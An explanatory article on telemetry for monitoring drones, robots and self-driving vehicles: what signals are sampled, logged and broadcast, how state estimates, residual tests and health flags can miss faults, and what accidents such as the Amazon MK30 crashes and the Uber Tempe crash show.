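# Telemetry for monitoring robots, drones and self-driving vehicles: what each signal reveals and what it hides

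## What telemetry is and how a robot produces it

Telemetry is data about a machine's condition and behaviour, measured by instruments on board and sent over a communication link to people or computers elsewhere. The word comes from the Greek for "far off" and "measure". Engineers used telemetry for power grids and canal locks before the First World War, and later for weather balloons, rockets and spacecraft. Warehouse robots, drones and driverless cars now produce it too. When nobody is on board, the person responsible for the machine may have no other way to know what it is doing.

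Even when a machine records everything, how well people can monitor it depends on what each signal contains, how often the machine samples it, how much of the data leaves the machine in time to be useful, and whether anyone can interpret it.

US radio rules, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) and taken from the international Radio Regulations, distinguish telemetry from telecommand, which is the use of signals to start, change or stop a function of equipment at a distance. When a drone reports by telemetry that its battery is at 61%, its operator can order it home by telecommand. A record of orders can be a poor guide to what a machine did. *AutoLab* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory whose remote users send a robot only destinations, while software at the site handles the turning and driving. In one run the software found and corrected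 a large movement error without showing it to the person who had written the script, so a user who kept only the orders and the arrivals would have had no record of the error.

A log is a time-stamped record that a machine stores for later reading, whether or not it also sent the data live. An event recorder keeps much less. A car's event recorder saves a few seconds around a crash, while an aircraft's flight data recorder keeps the latest data and overwrites the rest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes an "ethical black box" for robots that works like a flight data recorder.

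### The control loop and its six signals

Winfield and colleagues describe an intelligent robot, in what they admit is a simplification, as having one part that senses, one that decides and one that drives the actuators, such as motors, brakes, rotors or steering. For reading telemetry, it helps to add perception between sensing and deciding, where software turns raw readings into the robot's position and a set of objects.

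A drone might fly along a power line and photograph the insulators. A recorder that copies the raw readings from its camera, satellite receiver, rangefinder and inertial unit (a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes) captures the *sensor input*.

Perception software then works out the drone's *location* and most of its *body state* (speed, tilt and heading). The drone measures other parts of the body state directly, such as battery charge and motor temperature. The reported location is usually a computed best guess, or state estimate. Docs.rs' *Module mavlink::common*, which documents a message format common on drones, describes the global position as a filtered value that may combine satellite and accelerometer readings. Perception software also picks out objects in the images, and these are the *detections*.

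The decision software uses all this to select a mode, a goal and a path, and a copy of these is called the *decision state*. The last step converts the path into *control signals*, the commands sent to the four motors. The rotors move the drone, the camera's view changes, and the loop repeats many times a second.

Here is one second of that drone's telemetry. The values are invented, but the sensor rates resemble those of real machines. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025), for example, lists a weeding robot with a camera that takes 15 images a second and an inertial unit that takes 200 readings a second.

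| Signal | At 10:42:07.0 | At 10:42:08.0 | Live rate | Stored rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 184.0 m along the span, 24.5 m up | 187.0 m along, 24.5 m up | 5 per second | 50 per second |
| Body state | 3.0 m/s, roll −4°, pitch −3°, battery 61% | 3.0 m/s, roll −5°, pitch −3°, battery 61% | tilt 5 per second, battery 1 per second | 50 per second |
| Sensor input | image 6,105; range to conductor 8.0 m | image 6,120; range 8.1 m | none | 15 images and 200 inertial readings per second |
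| Detections | conductor 8.0 m to the left (confidence 0.97); insulator 14.2 m ahead (0.91) | conductor 8.1 m to the left (0.97); insulator 11.2 m ahead (0.94) | 1 per second | 15 per second |
| Decision state | automatic; follow span 14, stay 8 m from conductor | no change | 1 per second | on change |
| Control signals | motors at 56, 58, 55 and 57% | motors at 57, 58, 55 and 56% | 1 per second | 200 per second |

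### Why most of the data stays on board

The two right-hand columns differ because a radio link carries far less data than a drone produces. The live stream from ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, averages about 0.7 kilobytes a second for a multi-rotor drone with its motors armed, according to the project. For PX4, another autopilot, *Logging* puts the default log at about 50 kilobytes a second, some seventy times as much. Neither rate is high enough for uncompressed video. One colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels takes up 2.8 megabytes, so fifteen a second come to 41 megabytes. Even the inertial unit's data would exceed the live stream's average rate: 200 readings a second, each with six four-byte numbers, come to 4.8 kilobytes a second.

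Links also vary in quality and capacity. MAVLink's *Message Rates*, a guide to the drone message format, says that channel quality depends on distance and on the radio, and describes a command that changes the rate of each message in flight. ArduPilot's example of a low-bandwidth setting sends position five times a second, system status once a second and a summary for the pilot's display every two seconds, which totals 0.3 kilobytes a second. PX4 can send its whole log live, but only over a link that carries about 50 kilobytes a second, such as Wi-Fi.

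When the link drops, the operator has only the last values that arrived. Most systems therefore also send a small "heartbeat" message, whose arrival shows that the machine is present but not that it is flying well.

Data stored on board doesn't depend on the radio, but it can still have gaps. By default, PX4 logs from when the operator arms the motors until they are disarmed, and it deletes the oldest logs when the memory card fills up. Most of the cards its developers tested pause several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds at a time. If the buffer fills during a pause, that stretch of flight is missing from the log.

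A stored record also arrives after a delay, which can be long. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft experiment whose team recorded data on board and sent it to Earth afterwards. In ground tests, compressing a 5-gigabyte recording delayed the end of the recording process by about ten minutes, so the team turned compression off during recording.

### What a slow sample misses

Suppose a software fault cuts the command to the drone's third motor to zero for a twentieth of a second, starting at 10:42:07.43. The live messages at 10:42:07.0 and 10:42:08.0 both list that motor's command as 55%, and the operator's screen shows a steady flight.

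The general rule is short. If an event lasts *d* seconds, starts at a random moment, and the machine takes *f* instantaneous samples a second, then the chance that at least one sample falls inside the event is *d* × *f*, up to a maximum of 1. For this fault:

- At 1 sample a second the chance is 0.05 × 1 = 5%, so the live stream misses nineteen such faults out of twenty.
- At 5 samples a second it is 25%.
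- At 20 samples a second one sample is certain to land inside the event, though a single odd value is easy to dismiss as a glitch.
- At 200 samples a second, the stored rate in the table, the log holds about ten samples of the fault.

Faults can recur many times before the operator sees one. At one sample a second, the chance of missing *k* unrelated faults in a row is 0.95 to the power *k*, so it takes fourteen faults before the operator is more likely than not to have seen at least one.

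The fault may still affect other messages. Losing thrust from one rotor would tip the drone a little, so the tilt message at 07.6 might show an extra degree of roll. An operator would probably attribute that to wind.

A file can also grow faster than new data arrives. Smitterberg and Chen (2026), in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1*, checked 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. Their original logger polled for data and wrote a row 500 times a second, but new readings arrived only about 50 times a second, so 90.3% of the rows repeated the row before. A stumble lasting a twentieth of a second would fill 25 rows but normally include only two or three separate readings. In the worst recording, new readings arrived only nine times a second, and two others had stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds.

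The old files can't show whether the robot, the network or the laptop had stalled. Smitterberg and Chen's revised logger writes a row only when it receives a new packet of data, and stores running counts of packets and errors in that row, so a jump in the count shows that data was lost. A running count of zero-value commands in the drone's status message would also reveal its motor fault, even at one message a second, but not exactly when the fault happened.

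### Recording only on change

Other systems store a reading only when it differs from the last one. Klein and Jeong (2026), in *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, queried a transport robot once a second through eight-hour shifts, or 28,800 times a shift. The nine shifts they released have between 15,053 and 15,949 raw rows each, so storing only changes cuts the number of rows by close to half. Little is lost as long as the reader knows the rule, but a gap can mean either that nothing changed or that the query failed.

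*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder built for hospital transport robots, with filters that can also discard changes too small to matter. Someone has to choose that threshold in advance, and the result also depends on which earlier reading the filter uses for comparison. For example, the drone might drift towards the conductor at 1 centimetre a second while a filter checks its position once a second and ignores changes under 5 centimetres. A filter that compares each reading with the one just before it would never store the drift, whereas one that compares each reading with the last stored one would store it after five seconds.

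### Rolling buffers and triggers

A machine can also record data at full rate and keep almost none of it. ROS 2's *Rosbag2*, the recording tool of a widely used robot software framework, has a "snapshot mode" that holds recent messages in memory, discards the oldest as new ones arrive, and writes the buffer to disk only on request. The request can come after an event, as long as the messages about it have not yet been discarded. One documented setting keeps the last 10 seconds of messages, up to 50 megabytes, which would hold only about 1.2 seconds of the drone's uncompressed video.

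Cars work on the same principle, with a crash as the trigger. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a recorder that permanently saves the contents of a memory buffer when an event passes a set severity or sets off an airbag, so a near miss usually leaves no record.

The older US standard requires five seconds of data before the crash, at two samples a second. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 15 metres between samples. A Virginia Tech study for NHTSA found that five seconds was too short to record the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of road departures. The 2024 rule raises the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. A later rule phases in the change over four years from September 2028, according to Congress.wiki's *Event Data Recorders* (2026).

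### Whose clock

To explain an event, a reader has to use timestamps to put signals from different parts of the machine in order. Suppose a drone's camera takes an image at 07.40, the perception software reports a branch in it at 07.46, and the flight software commands a swerve at 07.47. The command reaches the recorder at 07.48, but the detection takes a slower path and arrives at 07.51. A log sorted by arrival time would show the drone swerving before its software detected the branch.

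ROS 2 replays messages in the order they arrived unless the user asks for the order they were sent. Smitterberg and Chen's timestamps mark when the laptop detected a packet, so they include the network delay. Mitrevski and colleagues use each item's own timestamp if it has one and the recorder's local time otherwise, so one log can mix the two. Klein and Jeong converted the times of jobs, dispatch events and robot states to UTC so that readers could line them up. The conversion gives the times a common format, but it would not correct a clock that runs fast.

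### Machines with no plan to report

So far the drone has consisted of separate modules, each of which passes a result to the next. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, describes a humanoid built along these lines, with an object detector, a footstep planner, a behaviour tree (a branching structure of actions and conditions) and a whole-body controller. Every handover between modules is a place where a recorder can copy a message. If *s* is the sensor input, *z* the detections and state estimate, *p* the plan and *u* the control signals, the chain runs

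*s* → *z* → *p* → *u*

and a log can hold all four.

A learned policy is a trained neural network that turns sensor input into actions, often without explicit intermediate steps. The chain shrinks to

*s* → *u*.

If a learned policy flew the inspection drone, the table above would still have rows for sensor input and control signals, and for location and body state if other software still computed them. The detections row could be empty, and the decision state might shrink to "policy running". A recorder could store the network's internal values, thousands of numbers for each image, but none of them has a label such as "insulator" or "keep 8 metres away". The policy may well respond to insulators without producing any message that reports one.

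The two designs overlap in practice. The detector in a modular robot is often a neural network, and a developer can train a policy to output detections or a plan alongside its actions. The presence of these extra outputs in a log does not show whether they influence the actions.

For either kind of machine, the size of the log is a bad measure of how well someone could monitor it. If the inspection drone aimed its camera past the power line and into a garden, its location, speed and motor commands would stay almost the same, and an operator with only those signals would see an ordinary inspection. The camera angle and the images would show the difference. It is therefore more useful to ask which signals would change if a given behaviour were happening.

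## Position, body state and control signals

The inspection drone's reported position, 187.0 metres along the span, is a state estimate, and the log does not contain the true value. A reader therefore needs to know how the drone's software calculates such estimates, and which errors remain in them, before asking which signals would change if the drone misbehaved.

### How a filter computes a position

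A drone gets its position mainly from a satellite receiver and the accelerometers in its inertial unit. The receiver calculates each position independently, so its errors don't normally build up, but a single position can be several metres out and new ones arrive only a few times a second. The accelerometers deliver 200 readings a second, but software has to add up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get distance, so a small constant error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high puts the position out by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

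Many autopilots combine the two with a Kalman filter, a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter first predicts where the drone should be, using the last estimate, the inertial readings and a motion model (equations for how position and speed change over time). When a satellite fix arrives, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (fix − prediction), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

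*P* is the variance of the prediction, and *R* is the variance of the fix. Variance is the average squared error, so a sensor with a typical error of 2 metres has a variance of 4 m².

At 10:42:08 the inspection drone's estimated position was 187.0 metres and its speed was 3.0 metres a second, so the filter predicts 190.0 metres for 10:42:09. Suppose this prediction has a variance of 1 m², and a position fix with a variance of 4 m² puts the drone at 193.0 metres, 3.0 metres beyond the prediction. The gain is then *K* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 190.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 190.6 metres. A real filter does the same with matrices, so it can correct position, speed, tilt and some sensor errors together.

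The live message contains only the 190.6 metres, so an operator cannot tell that the two sources were 3 metres apart. The result also depends on figures that a developer chose. If the developer had trusted the receiver more and set *R* to 0.25 m², *K* would be 0.8 and the drone would report 192.4 metres from the same data.

The source of a position can change in flight. The UK Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes the navigation of Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone with two combined satellite and inertial units. If both fail, the aircraft computes its position from its distance and bearing along the radio link. If the link also fails, it uses dead reckoning, which means adding up its movements since the last good position. A symbol on a map could look the same in all three cases, although the error in dead reckoning grows over time. Logging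 the source of each position and the filter's variance helps, but the variance reflects the true uncertainty only if the filter's model is right.

### Observability

A quantity is observable if someone can work it out from the available signals, given a correct model. Kalman also gave a test for this, which applies to linear systems. Write the state of the machine as a list of *n* numbers, *x*. A matrix *A* turns the state at one reading into the state at the next, and a matrix *C* turns the state into the sensor output, *y*:

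*x*(next) = *A x* and *y* = *C x*

The first output is *Cx*, the second is *CAx*, the third is *CA*²*x*, and so on. Each is an equation about the same starting state. The state is observable exactly when the rows of *C*, *CA*, … , *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, stacked into one matrix, have rank *n*, which means that *n* of them are independent. Later readings never add an independent row. (Known commands don't affect the test, because a reader can calculate their effect and subtract it.)

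Take a drone that flies along a line at a steady speed, with a position sensor whose readings are all wrong by the same unknown amount. The state has three parts: position *p*, velocity *v* and offset *b*. The sensor's output is *p* + *b*. With one reading a second, *p* grows by *v* each time while *v* and *b* stay the same, so the rows are:

- *C* = (1, 0, 1)
- *CA* = (1, 1, 1)
- *CA*² = (1, 2, 1)

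The row for *CA*² is twice the row for *CA* minus the row for *C*, so it doesn't increase the rank, which is 2 out of a possible 3.

Two different situations can therefore produce the same log. Suppose one drone is at 100 metres with an accurate sensor, and another is at 95 metres with a sensor that reads 5 metres too high. If both fly at 3 metres a second, both logs contain 100, 103, 106, 109 and so on. A reader can calculate the speed from the differences between readings, but can't tell which drone produced the log, however long it runs. Faster sampling doesn't help either, though it did reveal the motor fault that lasted a twentieth of a second.

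A second position sensor with no offset adds the row (1, 0, 0) to *C*, and the rank becomes 3. The offset is then the difference between the two sensors' readings, though noise makes it slower to find. If the second sensor has a random error of 2 metres and the first has almost none, a single comparison gives the offset to within about 4 metres 95% of the time. Averaging 100 independent comparisons narrows that to about 0.4 metres.

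All this depends on the second sensor being free of bias. If it also has an unknown offset, there are four unknowns but the rank is 3, so a reader can work out the difference between the two offsets but not either one separately. A known location can resolve this. If a drone starts from a surveyed pad, the operator can measure its sensor's offset before takeoff, but then has to assume that the offset stays constant.

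### Residuals, and how a slow drift passes the test

A residual is the difference between what a model predicts a signal should be and what is reported. For the inspection drone at 10:42:09 it was 193.0 − 190.0 = 3 metres. Whether 3 metres is a lot depends on how much scatter to expect, so the usual test squares the residual and divides by its variance:

*r*² / *S*, where *S* = *P* + *R*

If the only errors are random, this ratio follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 serves as the limit. For the drone as described, *S* is 5 m² and the ratio is 9 / 5 = 1.8, which passes. With a better receiver and a tighter prediction, *S* might be 1 m², and the same 3-metre discrepancy would give a ratio of 9, which fails. Because one healthy reading in twenty also fails, a single failure is only weak evidence of a fault.

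The test works well for sudden jumps. Now suppose that *S* is 1 m² and *K* is 0.2, and the satellite fixes start to creep forward by 0.1 metres every second. Each prediction starts from an estimate that earlier fixes have already pulled forward, so the residual never grows large. It is always 0.8 times the previous residual plus 0.1 metres, and it levels off at half a metre. Leaving random noise aside:

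| Seconds since the drift began | Error in the fix | Residual | Test ratio (limit 3.84) | Error in the reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.01 | 0.02 m |
| 10 | 1.0 m | 0.45 m | 0.20 | 0.64 m |
| 60 | 6.0 m | 0.50 m | 0.25 | 5.6 m |
| 600 | 60.0 m | 0.50 m | 0.25 | 59.6 m |

After ten minutes the drone is almost 60 metres from its reported position, but the ratio is only a fifteenth of the limit. Random noise would still push some readings over the limit, but this drift would raise the share that fails only from 5% to about 8%. With this filter, a drift has to exceed about 0.39 metres a second to fail the test without noise.

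A test that combines many residuals works better. The average of 100 healthy residuals should lie within about 0.2 metres of zero, so a steady offset of half a metre would be detectable. This assumes that the filter already has the correct speed, but most filters estimate speed too. Such a filter can account for the drift by raising its speed estimate from 3.0 to 3.1 metres a second, which brings the residual down to zero. This is the observability problem again, because a drone with drifting fixes and a drone that flies slightly faster produce the same readings. An independent measurement of speed, for example from a camera that tracks the ground, would distinguish them.

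The autopilot also uses the position estimate to steer the drone. If it holds a hover using these drifting fixes, it will fly the drone slowly backwards to keep the reported position constant. After a minute the drone is about 6 metres from where it should be, while its telemetry shows a steady hover.

### Commanded and achieved motion

Residuals can also compare a command with its result. In one example from Chen and colleagues' laboratory, a robot received a command to move 2.000 metres. About 25 seconds later it reported that it had finished, which meant only that it had carried out the instruction. Software at the site then computed the robot's position from its camera images of printed markers at known places. The robot was 0.209 metres from the planned endpoint, beyond the limit of 0.150 metres, so the software ordered a second move, which reduced the error to 0.065 metres. Nine of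 the 119 movement commands completed in that run needed such a correction.

The run ended when the cameras detected only two markers after a move, and only one was usable. The software could not compute a position, so it stopped the robot. If it had used the planned endpoint as the measured position, the log would have contained a residual of exactly zero, making the move look perfect.

A similar check works for each motor or wheel. When a wheel turns faster than the vehicle travels, as one did when a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, wheel speed differs from ground speed. However, a close match between a command and the response shows only that the motor is working, because the command itself may be wrong.

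*Software Coding?*, from CHIRP, an aviation safety charity that republishes official investigations, describes a British accident during a test flight in April 2024. When the pilot switched a four-motor drone to automatic mode, it climbed, veered left and came down on two parked aircraft. The software had commanded more thrust than level flight required because its developers had tuned its flight model and feedback loops badly. Comparing motor speed with motor command would probably not have revealed the fault.

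CHIRP's *AAIB Bulletin* describes the other accident, in March 2025, when all the motors of a delivery drone stopped as it followed its planned path at a height of 60 metres. A safety pilot at the landing site had a controller whose switch was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range, a software bug let that setting cut the power and disable the parachute. The pilots said that they had not touched their controls. The drone's position and speed gave no warning, and the motors responded correctly to the signal, but the recorded switch setting later revealed the cause.

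### Detecting a fault and naming it

The 0.209-metre residual showed that something had gone wrong, but not what. Chen and colleagues mention motor differences, battery state, wheel contact and accumulated turning errors as reasons their low-cost robots miss their targets, and any of these could produce the same residual. Fault detection means finding that something is wrong, while fault isolation means identifying the cause. Isolation requires residuals that respond differently to different faults.

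Consider a drone over flat ground with three measurements of height: a satellite receiver, a barometer and a lidar, which times the reflection of laser pulses from the ground. Software can compare them in pairs:

| Faulty sensor | Satellite against barometer | Satellite against lidar | Barometer against lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | large difference | large difference | small |
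| Barometer | large difference | small | large difference |
| Lidar | small | large difference | large difference |

Each fault produces a different pattern of disagreement between the sensors. If the satellite height is 66 metres, the barometric height 65 metres and the lidar height zero, the lidar has probably failed. Without the barometer, only the satellite and lidar heights can be compared, and a large difference between them does not show which sensor has failed. The table also assumes that only one sensor fails at a time. If two sensors share an error, a majority vote will reject the correct reading.

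The loss of a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, in June 2017 shows what can happen when an aircraft has too few working references. According to the United States Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the drone had four navigation units, and standard procedure was to disable two of them shortly after take-off. About 48 minutes into the flight, one of the remaining two began producing false data. The drone rolled until it was nearly upside down, dived, exceeded the speed its structure could withstand and broke up over California.

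The autopilot flew by the false data. C4Defence, a defence news site, quotes the report as describing control inputs "to correct the false roll data" and a throttle that stayed fully open while the nose was low. The control signals were a reasonable response to a roll that was not happening. The board named two causes, the false data and the navigation system's failure to detect them, and found that disabling the other two units had contributed substantially. Four units could have outvoted a single faulty one, but two can only show a disagreement, not settle it by majority.

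### The Amazon MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and flown back to its landing pad, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). It then cut power to its six propellers at a height of 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

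RecallCheck's copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power in flight. DroneDJ (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". Bloomberg, drawing on NTSB documents, attributes the false altitude to the lidar.

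The sources disagree about whether rain was the trigger. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by it. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The evidence for the false altitude and the software update is therefore stronger than the evidence for rain.

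The false "landed" state would have been hard to spot in the telemetry, because a normal landing also shows a height of zero, a status of "landed" and motor commands of zero. If the operator's screen took its height from the same estimate as the landing software, all the values on it would have been consistent.

Other signals should have contradicted the false height. Somebody established that the first drone was at 217 feet (66 metres), so some measurement, on the aircraft or off it, still gave the true height. A residual test could easily have caught a sudden error. With a variance of 1 m², a drop from 66 metres to zero between two readings gives a ratio of 4,356, against the limit of 3.84. An accelerometer reads 9.8 m/s² at rest on the ground and close to zero in free fall, so it would also have shown the mistake, but only once the drone was falling. That would have been too late, because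 a fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds.

Amazon declined to describe how the MK30's altitude systems work, so it is not publicly known whether the drone's software made such comparisons. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that the previous model, the MK27, had two "squat switches", metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. The MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Engineers removed the switches from the MK30. By that account, a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped an MK27's motors. Amazon called the report misleading and objected to the assumption that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. It said it had found ways to replicate those sensors, and that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident.

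"Landed" is a state estimate with only two values, and the software may cut the engines when it changes. FlightGlobal reported that in October 2014 a Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, pitched nose down into the ground at an airfield in Wales because its system had registered a landing while it was still 10 to 15 feet up. Another Watchkeeper crashed in November 2015. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes the head of the Defence Safety Authority, who warned of an "undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would lead to a false "Ground Touch". The aircraft had a switch on its nosewheel, but only to stop the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground.

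Failing to detect a real landing is also dangerous. Forces News reported that a third Watchkeeper touched down beyond its planned point and its computer did not register the landing. The drone aborted the landing near the end of the runway and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree.

### What public drone broadcasts contain

People outside the company that runs a drone can see much less. The main public source is Remote ID, a short radio message that US rules require most drones to broadcast, and that anyone nearby can receive with a suitable phone. A drone with built-in Remote ID sends these items at least once a second:

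- an identifier for the drone
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the location and altitude of its control station
- the time
- whether it has declared an emergency

Older drones can carry an add-on module, which gives the take-off point in place of the control station and leaves out the emergency status.

Of the six signals in the control loop, Remote ID covers location and a small part of the body state. It omits battery charge, tilt, images, detected objects, goals and motor commands. The rules only require the horizontal position to be within 100 feet of the true one and the altitude within 150 feet, each 95% of the time. A drone 60 feet above the ground could broadcast an altitude equivalent to 200 feet above the ground and still be within that margin.

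A drone's flight track may give no sign of a coming crash. On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's narratives, which draw on the drones' flight track data. Such tracks hold the same kind of information as Remote ID: time, position and height. The first drone's track looks like an ordinary delivery up to its last entry. The drone climbed, turned east and stayed at its planned height of about 200 feet until the data stopped about 150 feet short of the crane. At the MK30's usual speed of 67 miles an hour, it would cover that distance in a second and a half.

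The track doesn't show the crane because a position message describes only the drone. Ground crews had scanned the area for obstacles at 06:58, and the crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. The second drone still left the delivery centre about seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, took a similar route and hit the same crane.

Even the height is uncertain. The crane operator put the top of the crane at about 197 feet and the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. A drone at exactly 200 feet would have passed over the crane, so either the drone was lower than its data indicated or the operator's figures were too low. The track alone is not enough to determine which. The second drone's data show a descent from about 200 to 60 feet in four seconds, ending some 160 feet beyond the crane. The drone could have been falling after the impact, but FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the descent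 began before the impact.

### Health flags

Most machines also send health flags, which report whether their parts are working. The status message in MAVLink, for example, has three yes-or-no values for each listed component, which show whether it is present, switched on and healthy. A component usually counts as healthy if it has power, responds in time, passes its self-test and gives values within a plausible range. These checks catch loose cables, dead batteries and frozen sensors. They are much less useful against readings that are plausible but false, such as a lidar height of zero during flight, because zero is a normal reading when the drone is on the ground.

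Software can misinterpret even a correct sensor reading. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Predator, an American military drone, that lost its engine coolant, leaving a temperature sensor exposed to the outside air. The aircraft's computer interpreted the low reading as a cold start, overrode the pilot's commands and enriched the fuel mixture, and the crew had to bring the aircraft down in the sea. The sensor may well have measured the air temperature correctly, but the computer treated it as the engine's temperature.

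Flags are most useful when a part really has failed, if other software acts on them. A separate report in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how a Reaper, another military drone, crashed into Lake Ontario in 2013 after its satellite and inertial navigation failed and its autopilot received invalid tilt data. In a case like this, the flag has to reach the autopilot as well as the operator's screen, and the autopilot needs another source of tilt data to switch to.

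Spare computers have a similar limit. According to the Defence Safety Authority, Watchkeeper has two flight computers, and a monitor compares their health and selects one. This protects the aircraft if one computer breaks down. But if both run the same landing logic on the same sensor values, both can register a false landing even though they are healthy.

Summaries can hide faults that individual readings would show. The transport robot in Klein and Jeong's dataset has four wheel units, each with its own battery, and reports the charge of each. Klein and Jeong based their charging rule on the lowest charge. If the charges were 70, 69, 68 and 31%, the average of 59.5% would hide that one battery was much closer to running out. The robot also reports when it is stuck, which gives the time and place of an obstruction but not whether a person, a box or a mapping error caused it.

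Data cleaning can remove evidence that a robot lost track of its location. Klein and Jeong screened out records in which the robot's own location was invalid, but released the raw records alongside the cleaned ones. The cleaned records are better for studying travel times, but measuring how often the robot lost track of its location requires the raw ones.

If every health flag is normal, no monitored part has failed the checks written for it. The flags don't show whether the machine is in the right place, has the right goal or has recognised what is in front of it. For example, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 reported no faults.

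## Sensor input and detections

The Uber car's sensors worked, and its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. To find the failure, a reader has to separate what was on the road, what reached the sensors and how the software interpreted it.

A detection list doesn't show why an object is missing from it. Suppose a dead branch hangs in front of the inspection drone, but the drone's list contains only a conductor and an insulator. Low sun may have turned that part of the image white, so the camera didn't record the branch and the drone needs another sensor. Or the branch may be clearly visible in image 6,120, and the software that failed to detect it needs improving.

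Comparing the sensor input with the detections shows errors in the software. Anyone with the raw recording can do this years later, with a newer detector or by eye. Comparing the input with the real scene shows the limits of the sensors, but this requires a second source, such as another sensor, a witness or a visit to the site, because the recording can't contain what the sensor never picked up. Comparing the detections with the real scene gives the overall rate of misses, but doesn't show whether the sensor or the software caused them.

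Detectors also list things that aren't there, such as a shadow labelled as a branch. These errors are easier to find than missed objects because each one has an entry that a person can check against the image.

### What an empty list is worth

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 street crossings, and a pedestrian is in its way at one crossing in 100. If its detector finds 95% of pedestrians, the log should contain nine or ten. A working detector would log none in only about one in 14,000 such sets of crossings, so a count over many crossings would reveal a detector that had stopped finding pedestrians entirely. An empty list at a single crossing is very little evidence of failure, because a working detector also produces one 99% of the time.

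A detector's failure is much harder to notice when it affects only some objects. If one pedestrian in 100 is pushing a bicycle, and the detector misses every pedestrian who is doing so, the expected count falls from 9.5 to 9.4.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental system installed by Uber was driving a Volvo XC90 along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

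The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data into a list of objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the label to predict where the object would go. For example, it normally predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it discarded them and treated the object as new.

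| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | vehicle (from radar) | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | other (from lidar) | stationary, out of the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary, out of the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
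| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary, out of the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane; software recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
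| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | operator turns the steering wheel |

A single position doesn't show how fast an object is moving. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres in half a second, so two positions recorded half a second apart would be enough to suggest that something is crossing the road. The software collected positions for more than four seconds before it recognised the emergency, but it started again each time it gave the object a new label.

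Even when a label lasted, the software predicted her path wrongly. It predicted that she would travel alongside the car, because vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, which might have helped. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had built in a one-second pause for such emergencies, during which the car withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave no alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and it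 was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

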